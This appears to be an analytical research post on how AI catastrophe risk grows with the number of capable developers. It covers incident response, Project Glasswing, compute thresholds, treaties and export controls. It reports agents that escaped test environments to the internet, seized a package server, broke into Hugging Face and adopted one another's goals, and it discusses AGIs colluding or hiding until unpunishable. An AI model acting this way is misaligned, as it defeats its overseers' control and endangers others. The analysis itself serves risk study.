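Suppose 2% of attempts by AI systems to cause a catastrophe succeed, the developer catches 18%, and the rest fail unnoticed. If the developer prevents further attempts after the first one it catches, the chance of catastrophe is at most 10%, however many attempts would otherwise be made. If the developer never responded, a hundred attempts would carry an 87% chance. These calculations assume that the attempts are independent, but Clymer and colleagues point out that a system whose failed attempt goes unnoticed may learn to do better next time. Many systems acting at once would also leave the developer no time to respond.

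Stopping after a first failure works best inside one company, where somebody has the authority to withdraw every system. Separate actors have to learn of the failure, decide that it concerns them, and choose to stop. They have more reason to stop if failures are correlated. In the table's third row, if one actor fails, there is an 80% chance that the shared flaw is responsible and that everyone else has it too. If failures were independent, the others would learn nothing about their own systems from one actor's failure. The most useful warning would be a minor failure at one company, caused by a shared flaw well before that flaw could cause a major failure elsewhere.

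OpenAI and Anthropic both responded to the 2026 incidents. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model and its derivatives. It also locked away the model's weights and delayed its frontier reinforcement-learning runs. Anthropic began its review on 23 July in response to OpenAI's failure, which OpenAI had disclosed two days earlier. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests the same day because it saw signs that Claude might have reached the internet.

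Irregular cut off internet access for every model it tests, according to Semafor. Several developers used the firm, so both its original mistake and this correction affected all of them.

But OpenAI had been slow to respond to its own warnings. In late May, an internal team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, an alarm led staff to the ExploitGym test, but the on-call team advised against stopping it, saying there was no need. On 5 July, OpenAI found that agents had gained administrator-level control of the package server. It took the server offline and fixed the flaws it knew of, but restarted the tests two days later. By 8 July, the agents were back on the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI took the much stronger measures only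 after its agents had broken into another company.

If a developer with a large security team can misread its own alarms, a smaller one could easily dismiss another company's. It can tell itself that its systems are different or that the other company was incompetent. It may also see a rival's pause as a chance to catch up. A review like Anthropic's also requires a company to have kept its records and have the staff and computing power to search them.

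There is little evidence about how the least careful actors respond to incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose pauses are the best documented, had the two highest scores in the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index. OpenAI expects many other models, including open ones, to reach comparable hacking ability soon, and someone who runs such a model at home may never hear of the incident that should have made them stop. Careless developers also have less reason to stop than airline passengers do, because passengers risk their own lives on each flight, while most of the danger from a careless developer falls on other people. Carlsmith's observation that people would stop flying if planes could not be made safe, especially after the first accidents, may therefore not apply to these developers.

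How much this matters depends on who ignores the warning. Suppose the twenty actors, whose chance of failure averages 5% a year, fail independently, and one failure in ten is catastrophic while the rest are visible and survivable. If nobody responds to the visible failures, the chance of catastrophe is about 10% a year. If everyone stops for good after the first visible failure, it is about 10% in total. The average is still 5% if fifteen careful actors each have a 2% chance of failure a year and five careless ones each have a 14% chance. If only the careful fifteen stop after the first visible failure, the chance of catastrophe falls from about 10% a year to about 7% a year.

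## Whether leading developers can protect the world from the others

A developer that ignores every warning still won't cause a catastrophe if other people's defences stop its systems. The argument's fourth premise is that one failure is enough, because those defences won't hold. The per-actor hazard already depends on how strong they are, since it counts only deployments that end in catastrophe. Separating them out gives the aggregate hazard a third factor:

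aggregate hazard = number of capable actors × misaligned deployments per actor per year × chance that a misaligned deployment becomes a catastrophe

Suppose ten actors each have a 10% chance per year of deploying a misaligned system, and one such deployment in ten becomes a catastrophe. The aggregate hazard is 10% a year. If the number of actors doubles every two years and misaligned deployments per actor halve every three, the aggregate doubles every six years, as it did before. But if better defences also halve the third factor every four years, the aggregate halves every twelve years, because

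1/2 − 1/3 − 1/4 = −1/12

After ten years, 320 actors together deploy about three misaligned systems a year instead of one, yet the aggregate hazard has fallen to 5.6% a year. Because that decline is slow, the chance of long-run survival is only 18%. It would be 65% if defences halved the third factor every two years.

Defences have a great advantage over alignment methods, which make a developer safer only if the developer adopts them. Repairing a flaw in an operating system obstructs every escaped AI system, including one from a developer that did no safety work. But hospitals, water companies and home computer users have to install the repair, and there are far more of them than AI developers. The third factor can also rise, since more capable systems are harder to stop with the same defences.

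### The lag as preparation time

The optimistic case relies on the performance effect, which keeps the largest spenders ahead while older capabilities spread. Pilz and colleagues expect those spenders to encounter most dangerous capabilities first, and suggest that the spenders use their stronger models to build defences against weaker ones. For instance, a leading developer's model could find flaws in software so that its makers can repair them before anyone else's model finds them. Even if performance reaches a ceiling, the leaders can run more copies of a model than anyone else.

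The diffusion lag determines how long defenders have. Suppose half of all misaligned deployments with a new ability would end in catastrophe on the day the ability first appears, and defenders halve that share every H months. For an actor that gains the ability L months later, the share is

50% × 2^(−L/H)

With a lag of five months, this comes to 12.5% if defenders need two and a half months for each halving, and 35% if they need ten months.

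This kind of preparation depends on the time before other developers catch up, so it does not protect against a failure at the leading developer. The leader may also fail to notice what its model can do. Pilz and colleagues warn that some dangerous abilities may become apparent only after a model is widely available, and by then part of the preparation time has passed.

### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, the clearest attempt so far to use a lead in this way. It gave Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations, including Apple, Google and Amazon Web Services, so that they could fix their software before others had a comparable model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes the benefit as a "window of time".

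Finding flaws turned out to be the easy part. According to Anthropic's May progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026), the partners found more than ten thousand serious flaws in the first month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

Repairs to open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, have gone much more slowly. By 22 May, maintainers had fixed 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported, and some had asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write patches. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws of all severities and knew of fixes for 629, or about 12%. By then, the weights of GLM-5.3, which nearly matched Mythos Preview at writing exploits, had been public for two months.

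Critics put the number of fixes lower still. The security firm VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 217 in Anthropic's public ledger, only 15 more than in early September. That count probably leaves out some fixes, since Anthropic also counts those that maintainers released without an announcement. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) compares the 217 with all 37,966 possible flaws that Anthropic's models have found. This comparison makes the project look worse than it is, because outside experts had checked only 6,376 of those flaws.

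The unchecked findings also cause trouble, because false reports take up scarce attention that maintainers need for real repairs. The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 reports because they described no vulnerability, and rated six as minor.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Schneier complains that Anthropic withholds the details outsiders would need to check its claims. He also denies that Mythos Preview is better than other models at finding flaws. He may be underrating it, since it was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated network attacks. He also complains about the lack of repairs, and that criticism has held up well.

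The open-source figures probably understate the speed of the whole effort. They leave out the partners' own software, for which nobody has published a total, and companies can repair their own code without waiting for volunteers. Anthropic's customers fixed over 2,100 flaws in three weeks with a tool based on Opus 4.7, a model that was already publicly available.

### From a fix to a protected computer

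A fix protects people only once they install it. CyberScoop reports on a study by the telecoms company Verizon of how more than 13,000 organisations fixed flaws that attackers are known to use, as listed in an official American catalogue. In 2025 they fully fixed 26% of these flaws, down from 38% the year before, and the median time to fix one rose from 32 days to 43. The ratings agency Moody's found a median of 87 days, according to *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds* (Poireault, 2026).

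Some evidence, however, points towards faster repairs. Among customers of the security firm Synack, the average repair time fell from 63 days in 2024 to 38 in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *AI shrinks vulnerability exploitation window to hours* (2026). But organisations that pay a firm to keep testing their security are probably more diligent than most.

On recent measures, open-weight models trailed closed models in hacking by four to seven months. Anthropic says that a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview takes two weeks on average to patch. If organisations then take another 43 to 87 days to install the patch, the whole process takes between two and three and a half months, which is shorter than the lag. If maintainers instead take the full 90 days that software companies customarily allow before a flaw becomes public, the process takes between four and a half and six months,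 which is most or all of the lag.

So defenders can deal with one urgent flaw in time, but they have not been able to deal with thousands at once, because too few people are available to check the findings and write the patches. The median times also don't show how long the slowest organisations take, and an escaped AI system could use those organisations as a base for reaching others.

Publishing a flaw also tells attackers about it. The security firm Rapid7 found that the median time from a flaw's publication to its listing in the American catalogue of exploited flaws fell from 8.5 days to five, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Enabled Adversaries Compress Time-to-Exploit Following Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026). For the minority of flaws that attackers use, many organisations therefore remain exposed for weeks after the danger becomes public.

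That minority is small so far. VulnCheck identified 442 published flaws that Anthropic had found and knew of only two that had been used in attacks. In July, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reported a similarly low share for flaws found by AI in general. VulnCheck takes its figure as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger, but attackers would also use almost none of the flaws Glasswing found if it were working perfectly.

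### Who gets the defences

Large technology companies were the first to benefit from Glasswing, and they already had strong security teams. IT Brew's *Anthropic’s Glasswing spreads its wings* quotes Jessica Ji, a Georgetown University researcher, who calls it a "huge, open question" how much organisations with fewer resources will gain. She adds that many operators of critical infrastructure find it very hard to patch their systems at all.

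Anthropic has since tried to reach more of them. It invited about 150 more organisations in June, and in August it set up a $35 million fund of credits for securing open-source software. It also began working with security companies to build Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, into products that return only a suggested patch or an alert. This lets customers benefit from the model's skill without being able to ask it for an exploit.

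The spread of capable models helps defenders as well as attackers. Testing a network's defences looks much like attacking it, so the safeguards on closed models can hinder legitimate security work. Anthropic relaxes its safeguards only for professionals it has vetted, but others can use an open-weight model. A release such as GLM-5.3 may therefore lower the third factor somewhat, while also increasing the number of capable actors.

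Which effect is larger probably changes over time. IT Brew's *With Project Glasswing, CSA warns IT pros to prepare* (2026) reports that the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, warned in April that "attackers gain disproportionate benefit" while companies still patch at their old pace. Anthropic expects that software developers will eventually use such models to catch flaws before release, which would make software far safer. If both are right, the third factor will rise for a time before it falls, and new actors who arrive during that time will add the most risk.

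### Where attack is easier than defence

Fixing software flaws closes only some of the routes into a computer. IT Brew's *By the numbers* reports that 31% of the breaches in Verizon's study began with a software flaw. In the incidents Rapid7 investigated, attackers most often got in through a valid account without a second login check (44%).

If an escaped AI system used the same routes in the same proportions, perfect patching would cut the third factor by less than a third. If the number of actors doubled every two years, that growth would cancel the gain in about thirteen months. The real gain would probably be smaller, because a capable system that found one route blocked would try another.

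Some dangers are harder to defend against than hacking. Pilz and colleagues point out that even a very capable model of proteins might not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker model, so being ahead doesn't guarantee the leader a defence. A new drug also has to go through trials and reach everyone who needs it, whereas a finished software patch costs almost nothing to copy.

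The least defended field limits what progress in all the others can achieve. Suppose a misaligned deployment has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe through computer networks and a 5% chance of causing one with a pathogen. If defenders halve the first chance every year but make no progress on the second, the third factor falls from 10% to about 5.2% in five years and never goes below 5%. After that, the outcome again depends on whether misaligned deployments per actor fall faster than the number of actors grows.

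There is very little defence against nuclear weapons, and people have probably survived decades with them because few states have them and each fears retaliation. But the argument about AI concerns a world in which many actors can build dangerous systems, and the threat of retaliation can't deter a deployer who doesn't know that its system is misaligned.

Stopping an escaped AI system may also be harder than stopping a human attacker using a similar model. Arresting a hacker usually ends the attack, but defenders facing a system that copies itself would have to notice it, then find and remove every copy, including those in countries that refuse to cooperate. They might need their own AI systems to work fast enough, and they would have to trust those systems with access to other people's networks.

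One reader of Bergal's post doubted that leading developers could protect the world from the others. The reader thought that AGIs built by the same training method would probably cooperate without being told that the others existed, and that AGIs with different designs perhaps would too. Cheap systems could then act as accomplices of the most advanced one, and defenders' systems might fail when they were needed most.

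Another reader replied that the range of possible designs is enormous and that people, who are all built alike, often refuse to cooperate. Companies also have commercial reasons to adapt each system to its customer, and developers can train copies of one system to compete against each other. This seems right about present systems, whose behaviour varies a lot even within one company. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face adopted one another's goals, so defenders can't assume their own systems would stay on their side.

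In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky expects the leader to be about two years ahead, which is far longer than open-weight models took to catch up in hacking. He is still pessimistic because he doubts that the leader could safely run a system strong enough to stop everyone else. If he is right, a longer lead delays the danger without reducing it. Glasswing is weak evidence against him, because it involves people using a strong model to make others safer while they check its work, but patching software is a much smaller task than stopping every dangerous project in the world.

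### If the first systems settle the outcome

One reader of Bergal's scenario objected that the first AGI would quickly make things much better or much worse. If so, the number of actors a decade later hardly matters, because by then either a catastrophe will have happened or somebody will have made later failures harmless.

Let f be the chance that the first few actors cause a catastrophe. If they don't, let b be the chance that their systems give the world lasting protection, and L the chance that later actors cause a catastrophe without it. The total chance of catastrophe is

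f + (1 − f) × (1 − b) × L

The table sets f at 10% and L at 80%, then halves each in turn.

| Chance of lasting protection (b) | Total chance of catastrophe | If f is halved | If L is halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 82% | 81% | 46% |
| 50% | 46% | 43% | 28% |
| 95% | 14% | 9% | 12% |

With these numbers, making the first few actors safer is the better investment only if b is above about 88%. The objection therefore holds only if the first system is both powerful and very likely to protect everyone permanently. If f were 90% instead, as someone with Yudkowsky's views might suppose, later actors would hardly matter whatever b was, because few worlds would last long enough to have them.

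Another reader doubted that the first AGI would have so much influence. This reader imagined three tiers of systems, ranging from one expensive system to many cheaper ones, with $10 billion spent on each tier. The best system would account for only a third of the spending, and the reader expected the weaker systems together to be more powerful. The example fails if extra copies of the best system are cheap, because its owner could then run a great many of them. For current models, training costs far more than running one more copy.

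The record so far doesn't show a leading developer decisively protecting the world from the others. Mythos Preview gave its partners a head start of less than five months, and most of the open-source flaws it helped to find were still unrepaired after seven months. But the objection is about far more capable systems, which might act much faster than volunteer maintainers can.

If the objection is right, the argument from growing numbers is much weaker, but the danger remains, mostly from the first few developers to build dangerous AI. Their number still matters, because rivals close behind can push a leader into taking less care even if they never deploy anything. There may also be less chance to learn from mistakes. One of the readers expected few serious warnings, because an AGI clever enough to do real damage would also be clever enough to wait until nobody could punish it.

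The objector allowed for two ways many people might become able to build AGI at about the same time. In one, someone discovers how to build it when the world already has far more computing power than AGI needs, and the method leaks. In the other, a ban on AGI research works for some years and then fails.

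## Policies that limit the number of capable actors

The argument's fifth premise is that nobody halts the spread of the capability. Governments could try to halt it by regulating large training runs, restricting exports of AI chips or agreeing on an international halt. Developers could protect their models from theft and stop publishing weights. Most of these measures delay only some actors. Even so, a ban on dangerous AI that fails after a few years can be worth having if something improves in the meantime.

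### What a delay is worth

This example again starts with ten actors, each with a hazard of 1% a year. The number of actors doubles every two years, while the hazard per actor halves every 18 months. With no policy, the chance of long-run survival is 42%. The table shows how that chance changes under a policy that takes effect at the start and lasts three years, depending on what the policy stops and whether safety improves while it is in effect.

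| What stops for three years | Safety keeps improving | Safety stops improving too |
|---|---|---|
| New actors gaining the capability | 68% | 31% |
| All building and deployment of dangerous systems | 81% | 42% |
| All building and deployment, but costs keep falling | 54% | 9% |

If everyone stops for three years and safety doesn't improve, people gain three safe years, but the world restarts from the same position and the long-run chance of survival is still 42%. Keeping newcomers out without improving safety is worse than doing nothing, because the original ten actors run for three more years with a combined risk of 10% a year. In the bottom row, chips and methods get cheaper during the ban, so 28 actors instead of ten can build a dangerous system when it ends.

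Better defences count as an improvement in safety here.

A halt doesn't change the growth rates after it ends. If hazard per actor halves only every three years, a complete three-year halt raises the chance of surviving the following ten years from 15% to 39%. The chance of long-run survival is still zero, because the number of actors again grows faster than safety improves.

### How compute thresholds erode

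A compute threshold imposes duties or a ban on training runs above a certain size. It can reduce the number of actors who train dangerous models without supervision, but it covers less and less as methods improve. If the compute needed for a capability falls by a factor a each year, a capability that takes 10^25 FLOP today will take 10^25 / a^t after t years. To keep covering it, the threshold has to fall at the same rate:

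| Yearly fall in compute needed | Threshold after one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3 × 10^24 | 1 × 10^24 | 4 × 10^23 |
| 6 times | 2 × 10^24 | 3 × 10^23 | 5 × 10^22 |
| 10 times | 1 × 10^24 | 1 × 10^23 | 1 × 10^22 |

A lower compute threshold covers more developers who pose no danger. The database that Kumar and Manning used had over thirteen times as many models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP as with more than 10^25 FLOP.

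Regulators could keep their workload steady by tying the threshold to the largest training run so far, but the threshold would then rise while the compute needed for a given capability falls. Kumar and Manning cite growth of four to five times a year in the compute used to train frontier models. At four times a year, the threshold would be 64 times higher after three years, while the original capability would need a twenty-seventh of the compute. A developer could then use about 1,700 times as much compute as the capability requires and stay under the threshold. This kind of rule can help regulators address new dangers at the frontier, but it doesn't stop old ones from spreading.

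*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, finds that they tend to set lower compute thresholds than existing laws do. In one proposal, by Miotti and Wasil, member states would meet at least once a year to review the threshold. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, they would have to cut the threshold by two-thirds each year to keep its coverage the same. The review also notes disagreement about whether to count only the compute used in a model's initial training or to include its later training and use. Counting only initial training would leave out the later training that gave Z.ai's GLM-5.3 all of its hacking ability.

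### MIRI's draft treaty

*Taking control* (2023), a set of policy proposals on extinction risk, recommended banning training runs above 10^24 FLOP. MIRI's draft treaty used the same limit two years later. If efficiency improved threefold a year, a run of that size could achieve in 2025 what had taken about 9 × 10^24 FLOP in 2023, so the unchanged limit had become about nine times more permissive.

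*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft agreement under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until people know how to build it safely. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring. MIRI's own *Summary* of the draft adds a ban on further training of existing models above 10^23 FLOP. These limits are tight, given that the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

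To enforce the limits, the coalition would track AI chips. Anyone whose chips have more computing power than 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, would have to move them to a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each can perform very roughly 10^15 operations a second, so 16 running at half that speed would take about four years to reach 10^24 FLOP.

After three years of threefold annual improvement, training the same model would take only 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP, and the sixteen chips could do it in under two months. Training it without approval would still be illegal, but inspectors would have trouble noticing.

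To prevent this, the draft would have a technical body test new models and lower the thresholds as methods improved. In an emergency, the body's director could change a threshold immediately, for up to thirty days, before the United States and China had to approve the change. To slow the erosion itself, the draft would also restrict research that would dramatically reduce the compute needed to train general-purpose AI, along with work on more efficient AI chips and on training spread across many sites.

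Without the research limits, the treaty would resemble the bottom row of the table of three-year policies, with more actors ready to build a dangerous system on the day it ended. The limits would move it towards the middle row, but they are harder to enforce than the chip rules because people can work on algorithms with little equipment. To detect violations, Scher and colleagues would rely partly on interviews and whistleblowers. They acknowledge that new methods of AI development could make the agreement less effective.

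Safety research could also suffer if it requires access to dangerous systems. The technical body could help by authorising particular training runs for safety purposes, but someone would then have to judge whether a safety project was also advancing capability.

The length of the delay depends heavily on which countries take part. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States stopped, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but did nothing about the rest of the world, the next actor would probably catch up in a couple of years. If the hazard per actor halves every 18 months, a six-month delay would reduce it by about a fifth and a two-year delay by about 60%.

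MIRI argues that a halt could work even if some countries did not join, because a coalition that controlled advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing could detect and deter those outside it. The draft agreement also permits sanctions and, as a last resort, narrowly targeted cyber or military attacks on facilities that are developing superintelligence. These measures might make the halt last longer, but a mistaken accusation could start a war. Scher and colleagues acknowledged that, as of November 2025, the political will for such an agreement did not exist.

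### Chip export controls

Export controls make training and running large models more expensive for actors in the countries they target. If the cost of a capability falls 4.2-fold a year, a control that doubles an actor's costs delays that actor by about six months, and one that raises them tenfold delays it by about 19 months. A control that keeps an actor on old chips also makes its costs fall more slowly. If they fell only through algorithmic improvement, at threefold a year, a capability that first cost $1 billion would take 4.2 years to reach $10 million, instead of 3.2.

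Commey (2026) points out in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that American chip controls may slow the training of future Chinese models but can't stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing one it has already trained. The controls could still limit who runs a very large model. The developer of Kimi K3 recommends at least 64 AI chips to run it, far more than most people who download the weights will have.

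The United States has not consistently tightened its controls. In May 2025 the government announced that it would withdraw a broad rule on the worldwide spread of AI chips, before developers and exporters had to comply with it. In January 2026 it began to consider exports of Nvidia's H200 and weaker chips to approved users in China case by case, instead of refusing them by default. It also supports releasing American open-weight models, which help defenders at home and are available to anyone abroad.

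### Whom a withheld release slows down

Commey presents a mathematical model of what happens when a developer withholds a dangerous AI model's weights. It includes three groups: sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals; opportunistic wrongdoers, who use whatever is easy to get; and a large population of defenders. Actors who are denied the weights may instead steal them, distil the model, buy access through an intermediary, download a comparable foreign model or develop their own.

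Each route to a substitute has a yearly success rate. These rates add up to λ, and the average wait for a substitute is 1/λ years. In Commey's baseline case, λ is 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, so the adversaries wait about 1.05 years and the defenders about 1.43. Withholding the model therefore gives the adversaries an advantage over the defenders.

If an actor finds a substitute for a withheld model at a rate of λ per year, the chance that it still has none after t years is e^(−λt). After one year, this chance is 39% for sophisticated adversaries, 50% for defenders, and close to 100% for opportunistic wrongdoers. Withholding a model therefore works best against opportunistic wrongdoers, because they have few alternatives.

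Better security can keep adversaries from stealing capable models. If theft accounted for a quarter of the rate at which adversaries acquire such models, perfect security would lengthen their average wait from 1.05 years to 1.4. The benefit ends sooner if another developer publishes a comparable model, though by then the first developer may have a newer one to protect.

A developer can also give defenders a head start, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing. In Commey's model, this succeeds only if defenders have protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders finish at a yearly rate μ and the head start lasts τ years, the chance of success is

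μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

where λ is the adversaries' rate. With the baseline μ of 2.5, which means that defenders take about five months on average, a five-month head start succeeds 55% of the time. The open-source maintainers in Glasswing were far slower. They had fixed about 12% of the reported flaws after seven months, which corresponds to a μ of roughly 0.22 and a success rate of only 7%. That is a harsh estimate, since Anthropic had reported many of the flaws more recently, but it suggests that paying for more maintainers could achieve more than lengthening the head start.

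Commey compares four policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing the weights with safeguards is best in 44% of them, a head start for defenders in 31%, permanent control by the developer in 18%, and publishing with minimal restrictions in 7%. These shares are not probabilities, and they depend on the ranges of values Commey tests for the assumptions. With wider ranges, permanent control is best in 32% of cases, almost as often as publishing with safeguards.

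All of this concerns misuse, so it needs some adapting to cover a careless firm that might deploy a misaligned system. Such a firm is most like the opportunistic group, because it will use what is available rather than steal or distil a model. Withholding a model delays the firm only until somebody else publishes a similar one. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) note in *Beyond the Binary* that a company can freely publish a model that another company would consider too dangerous to release. If five developers each have an independent 80% chance of withholding such a model, the chance that all five do is 33%.

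The firm also gets the aims of whatever model it downloads. If the most careful developers withhold their models and the least careful publish theirs, restraint could increase the number of badly aligned systems in use. Özcan and colleagues propose allowing the release of any advanced model only if there is evidence that it is safe, under standards common to all developers. This would avoid the problem if the standards covered alignment and developers in every country followed them.

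### The letter in defence of open weights

In July 2026, American officials were considering a ban on Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July a group of companies published an open letter against prohibiting open weights, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Lichtenberg (2026) counted 25 signatories that day, including Nvidia and Palantir. By 3 August there were more than 270, including Google, Meta and Amazon but not Anthropic. Willison (2026) reports in *Open letters about AI development* that OpenAI signed after the launch. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had already told reporters that "having more models is a good thing" (Fortune, 2026).

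The letter first argues that open-weight models have economic benefits. Start-ups, universities and public institutions can build on them without training their own, competition lowers prices, and customers can keep their data and change suppliers. The letter also argues that open weights help safety, because attackers will have advanced AI regardless of the law, so defenders need it too, and because outsiders can find faults in a model they can examine. It warns that a few closed models would be "single points of failure" that someone could break into or that could fail without outsiders noticing.

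The signatories admit that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They ask for measures tied to proven harms and warn against "premature restrictions". Waiting for proof of harm is a poor rule when the first proof might be a disaster that people don't survive. Many signatories would also lose business if open-weight models were banned, because they sell the chips, cloud services and software that people use with them.

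The argument about outside checks is stronger. The retraining experiment on Llama 2, for example, relied on public weights. After the July break-in at Hugging Face, its staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, which refused because the records contained real attack commands. Commey reports that the staff finished the analysis, which covered more than 17,000 recorded events, by running GLM-5.2 on their own computers. A vetted emergency service from a closed developer might have done the same job, but Hugging Face didn't have one at the time.

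### Pacing the frontier

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed a less drastic way to gain time. He wanted independent evaluators to work inside AI companies, the companies to coordinate how fast they advance, and governments to cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to the first of these steps without waiting for others, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it.

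Evaluators inside a company could help it notice a misaligned system and make it harder to deploy one anyway. This might lower the company's hazard, but it wouldn't reduce the number of capable actors. A coordinated slowdown would delay the first appearance of new capabilities, and therefore their later spread, but not the spread of capabilities that already exist. If the followers didn't slow down too, it could also shorten the leaders' head start, leaving less time to prepare defences.

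The White House Accord, which followed later that month, doesn't limit speed. By December, OpenAI and Anthropic had released newer models. These releases don't prove that they ignored the proposal, since a slower pace still allows releases. But companies had committed only to the easiest of the three steps.

### The costs of having few actors

Policies that limit the number of capable actors also give those actors more power. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, expect the market for the most capable models to tend towards monopoly even without such policies, because training is expensive and serving one more customer is cheap. A dominant company can charge more, invest less in quality and cut off customers who depend on it. It also has more money for lobbying, so the regulator may end up shielding it from new competitors instead of protecting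 the public.

Concentrating AI development in a few companies can improve or reduce safety. According to Vipra and Korinek, a few developers are easier to monitor and have less reason to cut corners to beat a rival. But a monopolist's profits can pay for larger models sooner, and a fault in one model can affect every industry that uses it. They recommend regulating the leading developers like public utilities while keeping the market open to challengers. Keeping the market open conflicts with any policy meant to limit the number of capable actors.

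Companies that agree to slow down together may also break competition law. Vipra and Korinek suggest that regulators say clearly which safety agreements they will allow, while watching for collusion, such as companies evaluating one another's models too leniently.

An international halt or a single global project raises concerns about political power. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would create some paths to authoritarian rule, but they think the present course creates more. The treaty would also give up America's lead, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and forgo useful AI. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* favours one project with a monopoly on AGI, but only if the project also limits the leading country's ability to become a dictatorship. Those limits would have to constrain a government with the most powerful technology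 in the world.

The lost benefits are hard to measure. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of what open-weight models contribute to the economy, so they inferred the models' value from that of open-source software. One study projects that open-source software will add about 2.2% to national output in the long run. A ten-year halt could also delay medical discoveries, although MIRI's draft would allow narrow AI systems for medicine and science.

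How much a policy lowers the risk by reducing the number of actors depends on how trustworthy the remaining ones are. In the earlier example of nine careful developers and one careless one, the total hazard was 5.9% a year. A policy that removed eight of the careful developers would lower the total only to 5.1%, while one that removed just the careless developer would lower it to 0.9%.

Compute thresholds, export controls and the high price of chips mostly exclude actors for being poor or based in a restricted country. Wealth doesn't reliably indicate how careful a developer is about safety, as FAR.AI's results for xAI and Google showed. Licensing developers based on their safety practices would select for careful ones more directly, but it would require a regulator able to refuse a licence to a rich company.
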